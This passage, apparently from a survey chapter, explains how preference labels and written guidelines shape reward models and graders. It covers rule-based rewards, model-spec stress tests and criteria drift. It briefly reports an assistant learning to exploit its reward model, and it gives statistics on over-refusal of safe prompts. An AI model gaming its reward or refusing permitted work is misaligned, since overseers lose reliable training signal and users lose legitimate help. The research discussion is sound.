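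The predicted probabilities make a clearer case for keeping the raters' shares. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a prediction and what happened, so lower is better, and a model that always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. On PPE Preference, the MultiPref model trained on raters' shares scored 0.236. The one trained on the majority's choice scored 0.295, worse than always answering 50 per cent, because it was too confident about choices it often got wrong.

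The researchers also used the reward models trained on MultiPref to train an assistant. With the majority-choice model and the plain spread model, the assistant's quality soon declined as it learned to exploit the reward. Training with the anchored models stayed stable. The researchers measured quality with another reward model, so these results are not yet evidence that people would prefer the assistant trained with the anchored models.

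A reward model that predicts a spread of scores can rank responses by a low point in that range instead of by the average. In a test where the reward model picked the best of several responses, using the low point worked better. Suppose response A has an average of 3 and a spread of 2, and response B has an average of 2.5 and a spread of 0.5. A has the higher average, but B scores higher at the tenth percentile, about 1.9 to A's 0.4. Choosing B seems right for medical advice, where a response that some people find badly wrong deserves suspicion. But for the poem about refried beans, the same method would choose the version that nobody minds over the one that some people love.

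## When a model applies the guidelines instead of a rater

A model grader is a language model that applies the written guidelines to responses in place of a rater. Using a single grader avoids disagreements between raters and makes revising the guidelines much less work. In the ibuprofen example, raters had to produce thousands of new labels before the reward model stopped following the old rule. A grader can judge every stored response again under the new wording, so the developer doesn't have to train on labels from two versions of the guidelines. But the new wording can still be ambiguous, and a developer with only one grader has no disagreements to reveal the ambiguity.

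### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues noticed that good instructions for raters, with specific rules and examples, also work well as instructions for a language model. The models they tried were more accurate at answering one narrow question, such as whether a response contains an apology, than at scoring a response against a whole policy. They therefore split a sample safety policy into yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions, such as that the response contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's request or values.

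Separate rules rank the combinations. If a user asks for malware, the best response apologises and declines without judging the user. A judgemental refusal ranks lower, and a response that supplies the malware ranks lowest. Ruggeri and colleagues had separated the same two steps by having annotators record guidelines and using a table to assign the label. OpenAI could treat judgemental refusals more harshly by changing the ranking and keeping the grader's answers.

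The researchers then labelled 518 responses by hand, marking which propositions were true of each. They ran the grader on these responses, read its mistakes, rewrote its prompt and ran it again, often several times. This is the same revision loop used with human raters, but each round is much shorter because nobody has to wait for new labels.

Rewriting the prompt only helps if the grader is good enough to follow it. The largest model tested judged 94 per cent of propositions correctly on average, and the smallest judged 44 per cent correctly. A language model wrote the 518 responses used in the test, so the grader may do worse on faults that nobody thought to include.

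During reinforcement learning, the grader's answers adjust the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *c* is the response, *R*<sub>rm</sub> is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, and each *w*<sub>i</sub> is a weight. Most of the *φ*<sub>i</sub> are the grader's probabilities that particular propositions are true, and the rest are probabilities that the response belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal". *N* is between 18 and 23, depending on whether the assistant should answer, refuse firmly or refuse gently.

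Suppose the reward model gives a judgemental refusal 1.4 and a plain refusal 1.0. The grader gives a probability of 0.95 that the first contains judgemental language and 0.05 that the second does, and the weight on that proposition is −2. If nothing else differs, the totals are −0.5 and 0.9, so the plain refusal now scores higher.

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each prompt, with the policy determining their correct order. A fitting program then penalised every pair in which the better response didn't score at least one point higher than the worse one. The refusals in the example are 1.4 points apart, so they would incur no penalty. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

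After a policy change, the researchers would rewrite some grader prompts, correct the affected hand labels, refit the weights and retrain the assistant. Retraining is still expensive. Older human judgements also remain in *R*<sub>rm</sub>, so the weights have to be large enough to override them where they conflict with the new policy.

### How the method compared with human labels

Mu and colleagues compared an assistant trained with rule-based rewards to the two assistants from the over-refusal case, one trained without safety data and the other on the repaired human labels. The test had 353 prompts, 283 of them safe. Researchers on the team who knew the policies well judged the responses without knowing which assistant had produced them.

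| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score here combines safety, *S*, with usefulness, *U*, which are the two percentages in the table:

$$F_1 = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

It falls more steeply than a plain average when one of the two is low, and usefulness is low for the version trained on human labels.

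Rule-based rewards beat human labels by 5.4 points, which is more than three standard errors. They beat a model with no safety training by only 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Four in five prompts were safe, so even an assistant that never refused would look fairly safe.

The three assistants differ more clearly on a test of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 14.3 per cent of responses from the assistant without safety training, 4.8 per cent from the one trained with rule-based rewards and 1.2 per cent from the one trained with human labels. The human labels therefore produced the safest assistant, but it had the lowest F1 score because F1 gives equal weight to refusing too much. A company worried about weapons might weigh unsafe responses and excessive refusals differently. A better-planned round of labelling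 might also have raised that assistant's score.

Mu and colleagues suggest combining explicit rules with human comparisons, which would cover the qualities that rules can't capture. For example, a rule could forbid slang in an essay, while human raters compare essays for coherence.

### Rules that models read differently

Having several models apply the guidelines brings back the disagreements, which researchers can use to find faults in the text. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in conversations with users, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They then had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board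 wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. The models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of more than 300,000 scenarios.

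The next step was to test whether disagreement among models pointed to faults in a real document. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025. A majority of the judges faulted all five answers in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where the five models disagreed least, and in 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most.

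The researchers reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. That is plausible, but each model could also have made a different mistake. Even among the most divisive scenarios, about 90% had at least one answer that passed. An editor can therefore use high disagreement to choose which passages to reread, but still has to find the fault.

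Reading the flagged scenarios turned up several kinds of fault:

- Some clauses conflict. The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving risky information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher, answering may break the second rule and refusing may break the first.
- Some terms have no settled meaning. Two answers about charging different prices in rich and poor regions took opposite sides, and the judges found that neither kept to "an objective point of view". It isn't clear what an objective answer would have been.
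- Some rules are too coarse to rank answers. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model declined, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. All the answers passed.

The last fault matters most for preference data. When both responses satisfy a rule, a rater or grader can't use it to decide which is better and must choose on some other basis.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Any two agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of responses, and kappa for all three was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet faulted it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both readings are reasonable, and a sentence in the guidelines on whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy would resolve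 the disagreement.

Like an audit of raters, this method misses shared faults. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec also told them to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed, anyone who read only the divisive scenarios would have missed this case. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the scenarios were designed to provoke conflicts. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since.

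*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested shorter rules. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a list of principles for choosing between responses, and had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of them.

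At least one dissenter among five models is an easy condition to meet. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict only 13 per cent of the time, about half of the conversations would have a dissenter. The 85 per cent figure is harder to explain this way. It is also hard to see how anyone would apply that rule to a request for help with a spreadsheet.

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One leaves the rule alone and tells the models how to read it, for example narrowly, by its exact words, or broadly, by its purpose. On the five most divisive rules, the models generally agreed more with such an instruction than without one, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule. The other remedy rewrites the rule. A single model judges each case under 12 different reading strategies, and another step edits the wording to reduce the entropy of the verdicts:

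$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

*P*(*y*) is the share of readings that lead to verdict *y*. *D* is 0 if all 12 readings lead to the same verdict and 1 if they split six to six. He and colleagues report that the rewritten rules significantly improved consistency. But an automatic editor can also lower *D* by making a good but vague rule precise in a way that makes it worse, as researchers did when they told raters to count sentences. He and colleagues' formula can penalise long or heavily edited rules, but even a short, lightly edited rule can fail to express what the developer wanted, so a person has to check the new wording.

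### Criteria that change during grading

Rewriting a rule before anyone uses it is also limited because people often don't know what they want until they see some responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products on language models. The participants used EvalGen, a tool for setting up automatic checks on a model's output. In the standard task, a model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Participants wrote or accepted criteria, gave some outputs a thumbs up or down, and saw how closely the automatic checks matched their grades.

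The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that most were. One participant said of the criteria, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

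Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because the criteria depended on the outputs and new models produce new outputs. The participants had at most 40 minutes, so the study can't establish whether their criteria would have eventually stopped changing.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) also found drift, using a different design. Ten experts in nutrition or mathematics teaching, ten lay users of such services and five language models each wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then revised them after reading three responses. The experts added criteria when they saw errors and the lay users added them when they saw gaps, but the models did neither. The models dated from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so newer ones might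 do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that a grader will identify what its rules leave out.

This suggests that the owner of the guidelines should draft the rules, judge about 20 real responses, revise the draft, and then judge the first few responses again. One participant in the EvalGen study recommended looking at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The owner needs to repeat this process for each new version of the assistant.

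The move from "every name" to "most names" may have corrected an unrealistic rule, or the participants may have got used to a model that made mistakes. A grader with a fixed prompt doesn't lower its standard in this way. By running it on the same old responses after each revision, the owner could see which verdicts had changed and decide whether the change was deliberate.

### Raters and graders as readers

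*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that human and AI annotators face the same task, because principles such as "avoid harm" don't specify how to weigh them against each other in a borderline case, so the annotator has to choose. Human raters and model graders differ in what happens after that choice.

| Situation | Rater | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is unclear | Can ask, but may guess | Settles on one reading, unless it has an "unclear" option |
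| A clear rule gives a bad result | Can object, or may quietly ignore it | Will probably apply it every time |
| A response has a fault that no rule mentions | May notice and mark it down | Has no proposition that covers it |
| The rule changes | Has to learn the new rule, and the old labels remain | Can judge all the old responses again |

Suppose raters are required to prefer any response with a US hotline number, but one in five ignores the rule when the user is plainly in Kenya. Two raters will then agree on only 68 per cent of such pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), which is low enough for a researcher to notice. A model that follows the rule will give the same label on nearly all of these pairs if it grades them twice. Its agreement rate will look excellent, even though the mistake enters the training data with almost no dissenting labels to weaken it.

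*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) offers some evidence that models follow principles more closely than human raters do. The researchers had GPT-4o decide which of two responses each of 21 principles favoured. When none of the principles disagreed, human raters in Anthropic's harmlessness data chose against them 28.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's rate was 0.65 per cent, but it was being compared with its own verdicts. The human raters, however, had never seen these principles, which the researchers chose afterwards.

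Buyl and colleagues also compare annotators with judges. A court's reading of a law spreads slowly, case by case, which gives other courts time to correct it, whereas a model's reading can spread across millions of conversations as soon as a company releases the model. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an American judge who consulted a language model on the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", which can refer to changing how land looks or to looking after what grows there. An answer that presents one meaning as fact pushes aside the alternatives that the parties are arguing about.

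A model grader can give a developer some of the feedback that raters provide. The judges in the stress test could label a response "ambiguous", and they gave reasons for their verdicts, which Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used to trace disagreements to particular clauses. Collecting reasons from raters for every label would take far longer. But someone who can change the rule still has to see the problems a grader flags.

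### How developers divide the work

In OpenAI's 2024 project, people wrote the policy, labelled the 518 responses, supplied the helpfulness comparisons and judged the final assistants, while the grader applied the safety rules during training. More recent accounts suggest that models do much of this work. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that language models provide much of the training signal for following specifications and constitutions. In its collective alignment project the same year, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank responses under the Model Spec, but people decided which changes to adopt. Neither account gives the share of labels that still comes from raters.

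*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team outside the large laboratories that was building a chatbot with help from teaching experts. The experts helped write the criteria and rated responses, and the team compared their ratings with a model judge's. The judge's scores were not always consistent. The team ended up looking for criteria on which the candidate models scored differently. This is a practical way to choose between models, but such criteria may not measure anything that users care about.

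Disagreement among model graders could also determine which items raters see. In the stress test, the three graders' agreement rates imply that they disagreed on about 42 per cent of responses, though the share would probably be much smaller on ordinary prompts. A developer could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the other responses to raters, who would then spend their time where the guidelines' wording is most likely to be at fault. Raters should also get a random sample of the unanimous cases, without seeing the verdicts, in case all three graders have misread the same rule.
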